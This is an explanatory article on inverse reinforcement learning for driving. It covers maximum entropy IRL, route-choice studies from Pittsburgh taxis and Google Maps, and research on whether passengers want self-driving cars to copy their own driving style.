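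Equal shares can be the worse prediction. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they go around, most drivers would regard them as one route, and a 50–50 split between that route and path 3 would be more realistic. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after the example of a commuter who can take a car or a bus and is then offered a second bus that differs only in color.

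### Where the formula comes from

The exponential in the formula follows from a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Many probability distributions over paths match the drivers' average feature totals. Jaynes's principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum P \ln P$, which measures how evenly the distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favor some paths without evidence from the observed totals.

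To find this distribution, one maximizes the entropy subject to two constraints: the average totals must match the observed ones, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard technique adds a multiplier for each constraint, $\theta$ for the totals and $\lambda$ for the sum. Setting the derivative for each path to zero then gives

$$-\ln P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\zeta + \lambda = 0$$

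which rearranges to $P(\zeta) \propto e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}$. The reward weights are the multipliers for the matching constraints.

What remains is to find the weights. Maximizing the entropy turns out to be equivalent to choosing the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. If the recorded trips have average totals $\tilde f$, the average log probability of a trip is $L(\theta) = \theta \cdot \tilde f - \ln Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

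$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta$$

This is the observed totals minus the totals the model predicts. If drivers make fewer left turns than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the weight on left turns and recomputes the difference. When every action on the map has a certain outcome, every local maximum of $L$ is also a global maximum, so this process reaches the best fit from any starting point. At the best fit, the two sets of totals are equal, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

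Ziebart and colleagues wanted to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Adding up every path through the city one at a time would take too long, so they computed the expected totals in two passes over the map.

The backward pass starts at the destination, which gets $Z = 1$, and works outward. For a road $a$ with reward $r$ that leads from junction $s$ to junction $s'$,

$$Z_a = e^{r} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_a, \qquad P(a \mid s) = \frac{Z_a}{Z_s}$$

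In the three-path example, suppose the shared street and each of its two branches have a reward of $-1$, and path 3 has a reward of $-2$. The junction at the end of the shared street has $Z = 2e^{-1} \approx 0.74$. At A, the shared street has $Z = e^{-1} \times 0.74 \approx 0.27$, and path 3 has $Z = e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so a driver takes the shared street with probability two thirds. Its $Z$ is twice that of path 3 because it leads to two paths, each as good as path 3. The turn-by-turn model doesn't account for this.

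The forward pass starts at A with a probability of 1 and sends it along the roads in these proportions, with two thirds going to the junction and then a third along each path. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of visits to each road. Multiplying each road's visits by its features gives the expected totals for the gradient. The algorithm repeats both passes after each change to the weights.

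### The price of a left turn

Two small choices are enough to show the inference at work. Route A takes 10 minutes and has three left turns. Route B takes 12 minutes and has none. Suppose that 75% of drivers take B, and let $t$ be the cost of a minute and $l$ the cost of a left turn. A costs $10t + 3l$ and B costs $12t$, so according to the maximum entropy formula

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = e^{3l - 2t} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3, \qquad 3l - 2t = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

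That is one equation with two unknowns. If the driver minds losing time at all, the choice implies that a left turn matters more to them than 40 seconds, but it sets no upper limit on how much more. Seeing more drivers make the same choice would not narrow the range.

An algorithm will return an answer anyway. If both weights start at zero, the model expects a 50–50 split, with averages of 11 minutes and 1.5 left turns. The drivers average 11.5 minutes and 0.75 left turns. Observed minus expected is therefore +0.5 for minutes and −0.75 for left turns, and the algorithm begins by rewarding the drivers for every extra minute. It ends at $t = -0.17$ and $l = 0.25$, which fits the data perfectly and again describes people who like being in traffic. Maximum entropy picks out a single distribution over paths, but it doesn't always pick out a single set of weights. (Gammelli and colleagues describe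 the method as finding a distribution over reward functions. Their equations, like the original ones, give a distribution over paths.)

A different kind of choice settles the matter. Route C takes 10 minutes and has one left turn, route D takes 11 minutes and has none, and 57% of drivers take D. This gives

$$l - t = \ln \frac{P(D)}{P(C)} \approx 0.3$$

Substituting $l = t + 0.3$ into the equation from A and B gives $t = 0.2$ and $l = 0.5$, so a left turn is as bad as 2.5 extra minutes. The new choice helps because it trades turns for minutes at a different rate. A choice between six left turns and four extra minutes would have given the same information as A and B.

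Only the ratio has a clear meaning, because if $t$ and $l$ were half as large and the drivers twice as consistent, the drivers would make the same choices in the same proportions.

The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the percentages. The solution assumes that 57.4% of drivers take D. If the true figure were 55%, a left turn would be worth 1.4 minutes, and if it were 60%, the penalty for a minute would come out negative. Estimating such a percentage with a standard error of one point takes about 2,500 observed choices. Real datasets contain many different trade-offs, which makes the estimates more stable, but they will still be unstable for two features that nearly always occur together on the road. The calculation also assumes that drivers know how long the routes take, since a driver who wrongly believed that A took 15 minutes would also choose B.

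### Barriers and private reasons

The 2008 version of the method overvalues risky choices when outcomes depend on chance. Its backward pass averages $e^{r}$ over the possible outcomes, when it should average the reward itself, and the exponential gives too much weight to good luck. If the driver loses one point per minute and there is no school penalty, the lane to the station is worth −11 on average. The backward pass values it at $\ln(0.8\,e^{-10} + 0.2\,e^{-15}) \approx -10.2$, close to the −10 it would be worth if the driver could choose to arrive when the barrier was up. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias.

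Ziebart and two of the same colleagues corrected it in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the driver's decisions and not the randomness of the world. The result is a softened Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp\left[\, r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

This equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with the maximum over actions replaced by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is close to the maximum when one action is clearly best. The probability of an action is then $e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expression in square brackets.

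Economists had been using these equations since the 1980s. If the hidden information in Rust's model is how strongly a person is drawn to each option, and those attractions follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the observer will see exactly the softened choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that economists and machine learning researchers explain these probabilities differently. Ramachandran and Amir treat a driver who takes the worse route as having made an error, while an economist would say the driver had a reason the observer couldn't see. Much of the machine learning literature assumes that people prefer randomness for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone would.

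### Rewards from neural networks

All the methods so far need someone to list the features. If nobody lists schools as a feature, no amount of data will produce a weight for them. The methods also need a map small enough to go through every location, and known probabilities for any chance events.

Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that can learn its own features from more basic data. The network's reward still goes into the maximum entropy formula, but the program estimates the expected behavior from sampled attempts at the task, reweighted to correct for how it chose them. The program improves its policy only a little after each change to the reward, because solving the whole planning problem every time would be too slow.

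Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), from the same year, trains two networks against each other. One scores how likely behavior is to come from the expert rather than from the policy, and the other, the policy, is trained to raise its own score. This needs samples but no model of the world. But how often an expert visits a state depends on the environment as well as on what the expert wants, so the score mixes the two. A 2018 successor, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), splits the score into a reward and a second part meant to absorb the effects of the environment. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged robot. After the experimenters disabled two of its legs, the policy from GAIL failed completely, while the reward from AIRL allowed the robot to learn a new way of crawling.

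The proof that AIRL separates the two parts correctly applies only when the world has no chance events and the reward depends on the state alone. A penalty for turning left depends on an action, so the proof would not cover it unless a designer redefined the state to include the last turn.

Neural networks have recently made the Bayesian approach more practical as well. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called QVIRL that avoids most of the repeated planning. Getting from a reward to the values $Q$ means solving the planning problem, but getting from $Q$ back to the reward takes a single step:

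$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

QVIRL learns a probability distribution over the values and derives the distribution over rewards from it. It is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw images, which it did in two Atari games. In 100 small random grid worlds, its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method. A program can also use its uncertainty estimates to request demonstrations where they would help most. In a simulated moon landing, this worked much better than requesting them at random.

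The demonstrators in the grid worlds were programs that followed the Boltzmann formula, which is also built into QVIRL. The intervals are therefore reliable when the behavioral model is right, but the test did not measure how reliable they are for people who choose in some other way.

Another 2026 method, by Oğuz and Bray, removes the planning problem from the inner loop of economists' estimators. Rawat and Rust report that it makes estimation up to a thousand times faster and allows neural-network rewards.

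### When a reward beats a copy

The simplest kind of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state. Its best-known weakness is that small errors accumulate. A car that drifts slightly from the expert's path reaches a position the expert was never in, where the model's predictions are worse, so the car drifts further. Gammelli and colleagues describe a remedy called DAGGER, which lets the learner drive, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into, and adds the answers to the training data. This works well if an expert is available to answer.

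An inferred reward helps most with new destinations, like the neighbor's trip to the hospital. Say nobody in the data drove to the hospital, which is 14 minutes away by a route with four left turns or 15 minutes away by a route with one. If the penalty is 0.2 per minute and 0.5 per left turn, the totals are 4.8 and 3.5, so the model predicts that 79% of drivers will take the 15-minute route.

Ziebart and colleagues note that a road closure can also change the best turn anywhere in the network. A model made of turn probabilities would need a new set for every combination of destination and closure, and most of those sets would be based on very few trips. The weights stay the same, and they can also be applied to another city if its roads have the same kinds of features. But this assumes that the weights don't depend on the destination, and someone rushing to a hospital may not care about left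 turns.

If the test resembles the training data and there are enough demonstrations, cloning does about as well as inferring a reward. In experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods on a simulated highway and in the moon landing. But every method, including cloning, reached the expert's level with three demonstrations on the highway and fifteen in the landing. After twenty demonstrations of the game Pong, cloning scored 19.1 and QVIRL 19.7, a difference within the margin of error.

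Evidence from more realistic driving is mixed. Rawat and Rust cite a 2023 system by Yiren Lu and colleagues that combined imitation with reinforcement learning and had 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone. But its designers wrote the reward by hand, so the result supports using a reward but not inferring one. In a 2024 study, Zhuang and colleagues did infer a reward, using IRL, and it guided a car well in situations the car had not met in training.

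A reward may also let a machine do better than the people it learned from. Taking A loses 3.5 points and taking B loses 2.4. A quarter of the drivers take A, so the drivers as a whole lose 2.7 points on average, and a machine that copied them perfectly would lose the same. A car that maximizes the inferred reward always takes B and loses 2.4, which is better by about 0.3 points, or 1.4 minutes per trip.

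That is an improvement only if taking A was an error. On the economists' reading, the drivers who took A gained something the observer couldn't see, such as a bakery on the way. The softened Bellman equation includes those gains, which puts the drivers' average at $\ln(e^{-2.4} + e^{-3.5}) \approx -2.1$. A car that always takes B still gets −2.4, so it now does worse than the drivers, again by about 1.4 minutes per trip. The data and the inferred weights are the same under both readings.

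## What has been learned from the routes drivers choose?

Many drivers do not take the fastest route. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier study of 102 drivers in which only 35% of 2,517 trips followed the route that a popular route planner considered fastest. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (Kim, Kang and Sohn, 2026) cites studies that allow for congestion and put the share between 40% and 60%. The other drivers are either accepting a longer trip for some other benefit or disagreeing with the planner about which route is fastest. Two large applications of IRL, one in Pittsburgh and one worldwide, tried to infer from recorded trips what drivers are minimizing.

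### Twenty-five taxi drivers

To test maximum entropy IRL, Ziebart and colleagues collected twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. A program fitted the traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into trips wherever a cab stood still for long enough. Splitting the traces is harder with taxis than with other cars, because letting out a passenger can look like waiting at a long red light. The researchers discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the model on a fifth of the rest, fewer than 2,000 trips, and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

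The model described each route by 22 features. These were the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed range and on roads with each number of lanes, plus the number of times the driver went straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. The model used one set of weights for all 25 drivers. Given the start and destination of each test trip, it predicted a route.

On 52.98% of the test trips, the route predicted by the whole-path model shared at least 90% of its distance with the real one. The figure was 43.12% for a model that always picks the fastest route, 46.56% for maximum margin planning, and 50.75% for the costs learned with the turn-by-turn Boltzmann model. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning costs at all, and modeling whole paths added about two percentage points.

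The researchers converted the learned costs to seconds by assuming that interstate traffic moves at 65 miles per hour, so a mile of interstate counts as 55 seconds. The model has a cost in seconds for a mile of each other type of road, down to local streets, and for each kind of turn. It also adds 1.4 seconds for every road segment, however short. Fifty extra segments add 70 seconds, which discourages routes that zigzag through side streets.

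These costs include the effect of travel time, which is not one of the 22 features, so they don't show only what drivers dislike. The cost of a mile of slow road includes the extra time it takes, and the cost of a left turn includes the wait for a gap in oncoming traffic. Drivers who cared only about time would still appear to dislike left turns. The fastest-route model left out such waits because it used only the length and speed of each road. Some of the ten-point improvement may therefore reflect a better estimate of driving time rather than anything else the drivers wanted.

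*Navigate Like a Cabbie* used the same data from taxi drivers, who had rated five influences on their routes on a scale from 1 to 5. Accidents had the highest average rating, 4.5, closely followed by construction, the time of day and sporting events. Weather had the lowest, 3.6. The researchers added features for the time of day and weekends, along with traffic reports collected every 15 minutes. They also gave each road segment its own penalty to account for anything the other features missed. This model matched 61.0% of routes, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route.

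The rise from 53% to 61% overstates the value of context, because the second model trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. A test of predicting the driver's next turn gives a cleaner comparison. The model was right 91.0% of the time without context and 93.2% with it.

### Every road on the map

Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* applied the same idea worldwide. The Google team trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from different dates, all taken within a two-week period. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometers long and crossed about 100 road segments.

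The team counted a route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The fastest route was correct on 38.9% of car trips worldwide. Adding penalties that Google's engineers had tuned by hand, for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, raised the figure to 42.8%. The learned reward raised it to 49.6%, which the paper reports as a 15.9% relative improvement over the hand-tuned penalties. Average overlap with the real route rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. The paper also reports a 24.1% improvement for scooters and other two-wheelers. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes that figure as global too, but it comes from nine test cities.

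Planning afresh after every change to the reward is very expensive on a map of the whole world. The team's solution, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), plans carefully near the driver and cheaply farther away:

1. An ordinary shortest-path search finds the best route to the destination from every road segment, under the current reward.
2. For the next $H$ segments from each point on the driver's real route, the algorithm applies the softened Bellman equation, which gives every alternative some probability.
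3. Beyond those $H$ segments, it assumes that the driver takes the single best route from step 1.
4. It compares the roads this predicts with the roads the driver used, and adjusts the reward.

Setting $H$ to infinity turns the algorithm into maximum entropy IRL. Setting it to 1 gives Ramachandran and Amir's behavioral model, and setting it to 0 gives maximum margin planning. The best value was 10, about a kilometer of an average trip. With that setting, the algorithm produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

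The cheap long-range planning also avoids a way in which maximum entropy can break down. Suppose every junction offers two ways on and every segment costs $c$. There are then $2^n$ paths of $n$ segments, each with weight $e^{-cn}$, so the sum over all paths is

$$\sum_n 2^n e^{-cn} = \sum_n \left(2e^{-c}\right)^n$$

which is finite only if $c > \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If roads cost less than that, long wandering routes outweigh direct ones and the driver in the model never arrives. The team ran into this problem when rewards came close to zero, and proved that RHIP with a finite $H$ does not have it.

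Barnes compares RHIP to the way people plan the next hour in detail and the next five years only roughly. The team suggests that $H = 10$ worked best because drivers plan like this. That may be true, but the match rates are weak evidence for it, because three different accounts of how people choose predicted routes almost equally well. With the most detailed reward, RHIP matched 50.3% of car routes in the nine test cities, maximum entropy 50.1% and Ramachandran and Amir's model 49.9%.

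The choice of reward function mattered much more, as RHIP's results in the nine cities show:

| Reward | Learned numbers, worldwide | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | none | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | none | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on features | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
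| One number per road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus one number per segment | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, the best reward gained 7.6 points over the hand-set penalties. A neural network that used only general features, such as road type, surface and speed limit, gained 3.5. The rest of the gain required a separate number for each stretch of road. That number can stand for anything that makes drivers use or avoid the road, such as a pleasant view, potholes or a school. It improves the prediction without identifying the reason, and it doesn't help with roads that aren't in the data.

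### The gate in Nottingham

In one place the team did find out what the number stood for. A road in Nottingham has a large gate across it, and because of the gate, Google's data marked the road as private property. Google Maps therefore sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. But the gate is almost never closed, and people regularly drove straight through. The algorithm responded by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. (The program keeps every road's total reward at or below zero, so the bonus only offsets the old penalty. A road with a positive total would be worth circling forever, like the targets in the boat race.)

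This reward improved the route, but drivers in Nottingham have no preference for driving through gates. They presumably wanted a short and easy trip, as the old reward already assumed, and they knew something about the road that Google didn't. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on route choice, makes the general point that which roads connect is a fact about the environment and does not belong in the reward.

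Storing the fact in a learned bonus instead of the map causes errors when the fact changes. If the owner started locking the gate, the map would need updating, but drivers' preferences would not have changed. The learned bonus would keep favoring the road until data from enough new trips removed it. In a similar case in Syracuse, New York, the road is sometimes closed, so a fixed bonus will sometimes be wrong.

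A third example, from Spokane, Washington, involves the opposite map error. The map showed a route as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the algorithm learned a large penalty for the blocked segment. The team had found the Spokane and Syracuse examples by looking for the largest road-specific rewards in each region. Anyone who took the size of a learned reward as a measure of how much people care would have ranked these map errors among the things people care about most.

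Errors like these don't account for all 360 million numbers, and many of the smaller numbers may well reflect drivers' real preferences. But the match rate rises in the same way whether a number reflects a preference or corrects an error in the map.

### Whose preferences?

Using a single reward for many people also assumes they want roughly the same thing. Ziebart and colleagues tested this by showing 21 college students maps of familiar trips and asking which route they would take in six situations, including rush hour, midnight and just after snowfall. For the trip the students knew best, they had seven routes to choose from, and no route got more than eight votes in any situation. Only six students chose the same route in all six situations. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that never got more than two votes.

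The students also disagreed about what makes a drive pleasant. Eight liked routes through unfamiliar areas, nine disliked them and four didn't care. A single reward fitted to all the students would give unfamiliar areas a weight near zero, which is accurate only for the four who didn't care.

Google's reward is pooled too, but only within regions, with a separate model trained for each. The models were less accurate outside their own regions, which the team interprets as a sign of local preferences. The drop weakens the hope that weights learned in one city will carry over to another, but it could have causes other than preferences. Suppose unpaved roads are rutted in one region and well kept in another. Drivers who all want the same smooth ride would avoid unpaved roads only in the first region, and models whose data recorded only "unpaved" would learn a different penalty for each. Tran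 and colleagues list other things a reward can absorb in this way, including congestion and GPS errors.

One remedy for pooling is to learn a reward for each person. *Navigation Made Personal* (2016) did this with Bing Maps and traces from 85 volunteers. Each personal cost function took about 30 seconds to compute, and personalization improved route quality for almost everyone. Kim and colleagues go further and estimate the cost of every road as a particular driver perceives it on a particular trip. They assume that the driver always takes the route with the lowest perceived cost. Many sets of costs would explain the same route, so the data alone can't determine them, and the method adds a penalty that keeps them close to average travel times.

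All the trips in Google's data come from active navigation mode, in which the app tells the driver where to turn. A driver who follows every instruction demonstrates Google's judgment. Tran and colleagues object that a platform selected these routes, so they need not reveal what the population prefers.

It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. If people were mostly following the old system's suggestions, the old system had an unfair advantage in the test, and beating it is more impressive. But the study used fixed travel times estimated from past traffic. If the app's suggestions reflected live traffic, the learned reward may partly imitate Google's live route planner.

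### What a correct prediction is worth

About half of all car trips still differed from the route with the highest learned reward, but an exact match is a strict test. An average trip has 100 segments, so a model that predicted each segment with 99.3% accuracy, with independent errors, would match only half of the trips. And when people disagree as much as the students did, no single route can match them all. The best possible guess for the students' most familiar trip would have been right 38% of the time. A model could therefore be right about people's average trade-offs and still miss many trips.

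Even when a model correctly predicts a driver's route, the driver may not have been happy with it. If he takes the main road because he has never heard of a lane he would have preferred, a model that predicted the main road still counts as successful. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged in 2008 that the quality of a recommendation is difficult to assess, and tested predictions instead. Barnes reports "intuitive wins" for users in live experiments, where some people get the new routes and others the old ones, but gives no numbers. According to the Google paper, the system will learn "some rewards which do not reflect users' true latent preferences", despite much effort to remove poor routes from the data.

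Still, the predictions are more than curve fitting. In the first Pittsburgh study, a model with 22 features and fewer than 2,000 training trips predicted thousands of trips it had never seen. It had far too few weights to memorize routes, so its success must come from regularities that hold across drivers and destinations. Memorizing also worked badly in the second study, where a model that stored the usual turn at each junction matched only about 30% of routes, half as many as the model with learned costs.

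Google's two-wheeler results also support this. The hand-set penalties predicted two-wheeler routes slightly less well than assuming that riders take the fastest route, while a reward learned from features alone improved predictions by about five points. The engineers' intuitions about undesirable roads apparently didn't suit people on scooters, and weights learned from the riders' own trips worked better. Tran and colleagues also describe a 2023 study of Shanghai taxis by Zhao and Liang, in which a learned reward predicted routes to destinations left out of the training data.

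So the learned rewards contain information about how drivers trade one feature of a route against another, but these results don't show whether the trade-offs stay the same when conditions change. Predicting new trips on the same roads in the same few weeks is only a weak test of this. A stronger test would be to predict how drivers will respond to a new toll or a closed bridge before it happens, and then check. Tran and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2026 but doesn't aim to be exhaustive, find little evidence of this kind, or of rewards that work on a different road network. They also list no route study larger than Google's.

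Left turns show why such a test matters. Suppose a model learns that drivers will go 30 seconds out of their way to avoid one. They might expect to wait 20 seconds for a gap in the traffic, and accept another 10 seconds of driving to avoid the strain of judging the gap. In a self-driving car, the wait would remain but the strain would be gone, so the route planner should add a penalty of 20 seconds for a left turn. The right penalty would be 30 seconds if drivers were avoiding only the wait, and zero if they were avoiding only the strain. The recorded routes would be the same in all three cases.

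## Do people want a car to drive the way they drive?

Drivers may avoid left turns because of a strain that only a driver feels, so their choices may not show what they would want as passengers. The same doubt applies to most of what a car does on the road, such as how closely it follows the car in front, how small a gap it merges into, and whether it lets someone else go first. A person who tailgates with a foot over the brake may not enjoy sitting in the back while a self-driving car tailgates.

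For years, researchers studying personal driving styles assumed that people would want a car to drive like them, and several groups used IRL to learn a user's style from the user's own driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption by having people ride in a car that drove exactly as they did, without telling them that the style was their own.

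### Fifteen drivers become passengers

Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, completing 14 tasks such as merging onto an expressway and turning left at a light. In a second session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car performed some of the same tasks in four styles: the student's own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. To keep the students from recognizing their own driving, the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order of the rides and smoothed out wobbles caused by the simulator's oversensitive steering.

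The researchers scored each style for defensiveness, using measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in a turn. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one of the four test tasks.

Most of the students thought they were choosing their own style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the ride they believed was closest to how they drive, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which ride that was. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs (0.86), but that belief correlated much less with how they had driven (0.40). If a company had asked these students whether they wanted a car that drives like them, they would probably have said yes. If it had then trained the car on recordings of their driving, many would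 have got a style they liked less.

The study is small, and its main result varied by task. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, a lane change with another car approaching fast and a left turn at a light. On another lane-change task, the average choice was *more* aggressive than the students' own driving. One student complained about a ride that reproduced their own driving, saying "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The statistical test also treated about 60 ratings as independent, although they came from 15 people. Twelve of the 15 were between 18 and 24. The simulator also didn't move, so nobody felt the braking.

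In a later survey of 352 people, most said they wanted a self-driving car to drive like a less aggressive version of themselves. That supports the finding about caution but fits less well with the students' preference for the style they believed was their own, since most respondents wanted the car to drive differently from how they said they drove.

A study of personality gives another reason to doubt that people want a car to drive the way they do. According to the University of Michigan's *What humans want in an automated vehicle*, riders felt least safe when they scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability but the car scored lower. Extroversion and openness to experience had no effect. The researchers advised making cars agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, based on what most riders want rather than on each rider's personality.

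Basu and colleagues point out that users can easily demonstrate how they drive but may be unable to demonstrate how they want to be driven. Better IRL algorithms would not solve this problem.

### Grading the recorded drive

People can also judge driving without driving themselves. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built on such judgments, released by the robotaxi company Waymo. It has 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each, chosen because they show rare events, such as a cyclist losing control, furniture on the road or a fire at the roadside. In one sample of 6.4 million miles of driving logs, software flagged 6,888 miles as unusual, and people then rejected about 70% of those.

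Researchers usually test a driving model on such a scene by having it plan a path for the next few seconds and measuring that path's average distance from the one the recorded car took. This works badly when there are several good options. Suppose a box lies in the road and the recorded car passed two meters to its left. A path two meters to the right of the box is safe, but it is four meters from the recorded path. A path straight into the box is only two meters from the recorded path, so the measure ranks the collision above the safe alternative.

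Waymo therefore asked trained raters to compare several paths. When a hazard becomes visible, a model generates up to 64 possible five-second paths, and a filter usually cuts these to fewer than 12. The raters choose three, at least one of which must be good, and score each from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may take off more if a path has several faults.

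A driving model then earns the score of a rated path that it stays close to. If the rated path has score $s$, the model gets

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}$$

where $d$ is the model's distance from that path divided by a tolerance. At 25 miles per hour or more, the tolerance after three seconds is 1 meter sideways and 4 meters lengthwise, and $d$ is the larger of the two ratios. A car that is 1.2 meters to the side of a 10-point path gets $10 \times 0.1^{0.2} \approx 6.3$. The model gets the best result from the three rated paths, averaged over two moments, three and five seconds ahead. No score falls below 4, which is what a car gets for turning right when all three rated paths turn left.

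Across 19 models submitted to Waymo's public ranking, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between these scores and closeness to the recorded drive. *FROST-Drive* (2026), a model trained directly to raise the rater score, would have ranked third with 7.86. Over the first three seconds, its paths were on average 2.5 meters from the recorded ones, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 meters for the five other models in the paper's comparison.

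The recorded drives also fall short of a perfect score by this standard. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they score 8.13 on the 479 scenes whose ratings Waymo made public. They may have lost some points for bad driving and others because their paths fell between the three rated ones. The score also doesn't measure human drivers alone, because Waymo's recordings mix manual and autonomous driving.

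An imitation-trained version of Poutine scored 8.12 on the same scenes, almost matching the drives it imitated. Rowe and colleagues then trained it further, using the raters' scores on fewer than 500 scenes as a reward. On a separate test set whose ratings Waymo keeps hidden, this raised the score from 7.91 to 7.99, and the model came first in Waymo's 2025 challenge.

Later models have scored higher than the recorded drive. *SWIFT* (2026) scores 8.27 on the public scenes and 8.005 on the hidden ones. The best published result on the hidden scenes is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), whose system adjusts how strongly a driving model's written reasoning influences its path. That score isn't directly comparable to the recorded drive's 8.13, which comes from different scenes.

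Models can also beat people on NAVSIM, which scores driving with a formula. *DriveZero* (2026), which used no human paths in training, matched the human drivers' score of 94.8, and a larger version beat it. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) searched 317 million alternative paths and, in 61% of scenes, found one that outscored the human's. Of the roughly 45,000 human drives that scored below 95, all but 160 lost weighted points only for making too little progress. By this formula, human drivers' usual fault is driving too slowly, whereas the student passengers mostly preferred slower driving.

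### Learning one person's style

Relying on raters produces one driving standard for everybody, but other researchers still want a car that suits its owner. Four recent projects with this aim differ in how much of the reward is learned.

*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 people in the CARLA simulator. Each drove four one-kilometer routes, two of them eight times and the other two twice. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 people in 20 CARLA situations, such as overtaking and merging, and let the user add instructions like "I'm late for work". *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave the user a slider that runs from cautious to aggressive. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) recorded ten pairs of people who chatted while driving through office corridors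 in single-seat mobility vehicles, the kind that people use in hospitals and retirement homes.

| Project | Learned | Set by people |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | How to turn a path into ten style measurements | The goal of matching the driver's own measurements |
| Wang and colleagues, habits | A numerical profile of each driver | The goal of matching the driver's own actions |
| Wang and colleagues, instructions | Nothing from drivers: a language model proposes weights for safety, efficiency and comfort | Limits on the weights, and a final review by experts |
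| Liu and colleagues | A score for aggressiveness | The rule that says which of two maneuvers is more aggressive |
| Morales and Ferreri | Preferred distances and speeds, and a first set of weights | The list of features, several of the final weights, all safety rules |

The data from the 50 drivers confirm that people have their own driving styles. Dong and colleagues scored how similar two sets of drives were, with 1 as the maximum. Drives by the same person scored 0.94 on average, and drives by different people 0.68. The score was based on the ten measurements that varied most from driver to driver. These are good for telling people apart, but they may not be the ones people care about.

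Making a car resemble its driver proved much harder. Personal training raised the average similarity between the car and the driver from 0.665 to 0.680. That is about a twentieth of the way to 0.94, and it leaves the car roughly as similar to its owner as a stranger would be. For comparison, the researchers also tried other methods, and IRL came last of the five at reproducing a driver's style, behind plain behavior cloning. (Since the test measured resemblance, it suited methods that copy.)

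In a study with 50 participants, 76% preferred the personalized car to the ordinary one on one route and 72% on the other. They may have wanted a car that drives like them, or they may have just preferred a car that drove better, because the personal training also improved the car's general driving, raising its simulator score from 58 to 70 out of 100. The study didn't include a third car that was equally competent but more cautious than the participants, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

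Wang and colleagues got a closer resemblance, at least to the eye. Ten evaluators compared recordings of four drivers with the car's imitations and rated how similar they were. The average ratings were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. Two of the four drivers had contributed nothing to the training, so the car imitated them using a written profile based on a questionnaire. The study didn't test whether the drivers would want to ride in a car that drove like them.

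The instructions are more useful for someone who wants a car to drive differently than they do. Changing the instruction from conservative to aggressive raised the car's average speed from 6.2 to 7.7 meters per second and cut the average gap to the car ahead from 30 to 26 meters. The slider in *STAGE* also lets a passenger adjust the ride until it feels right, without knowing their own driving style.

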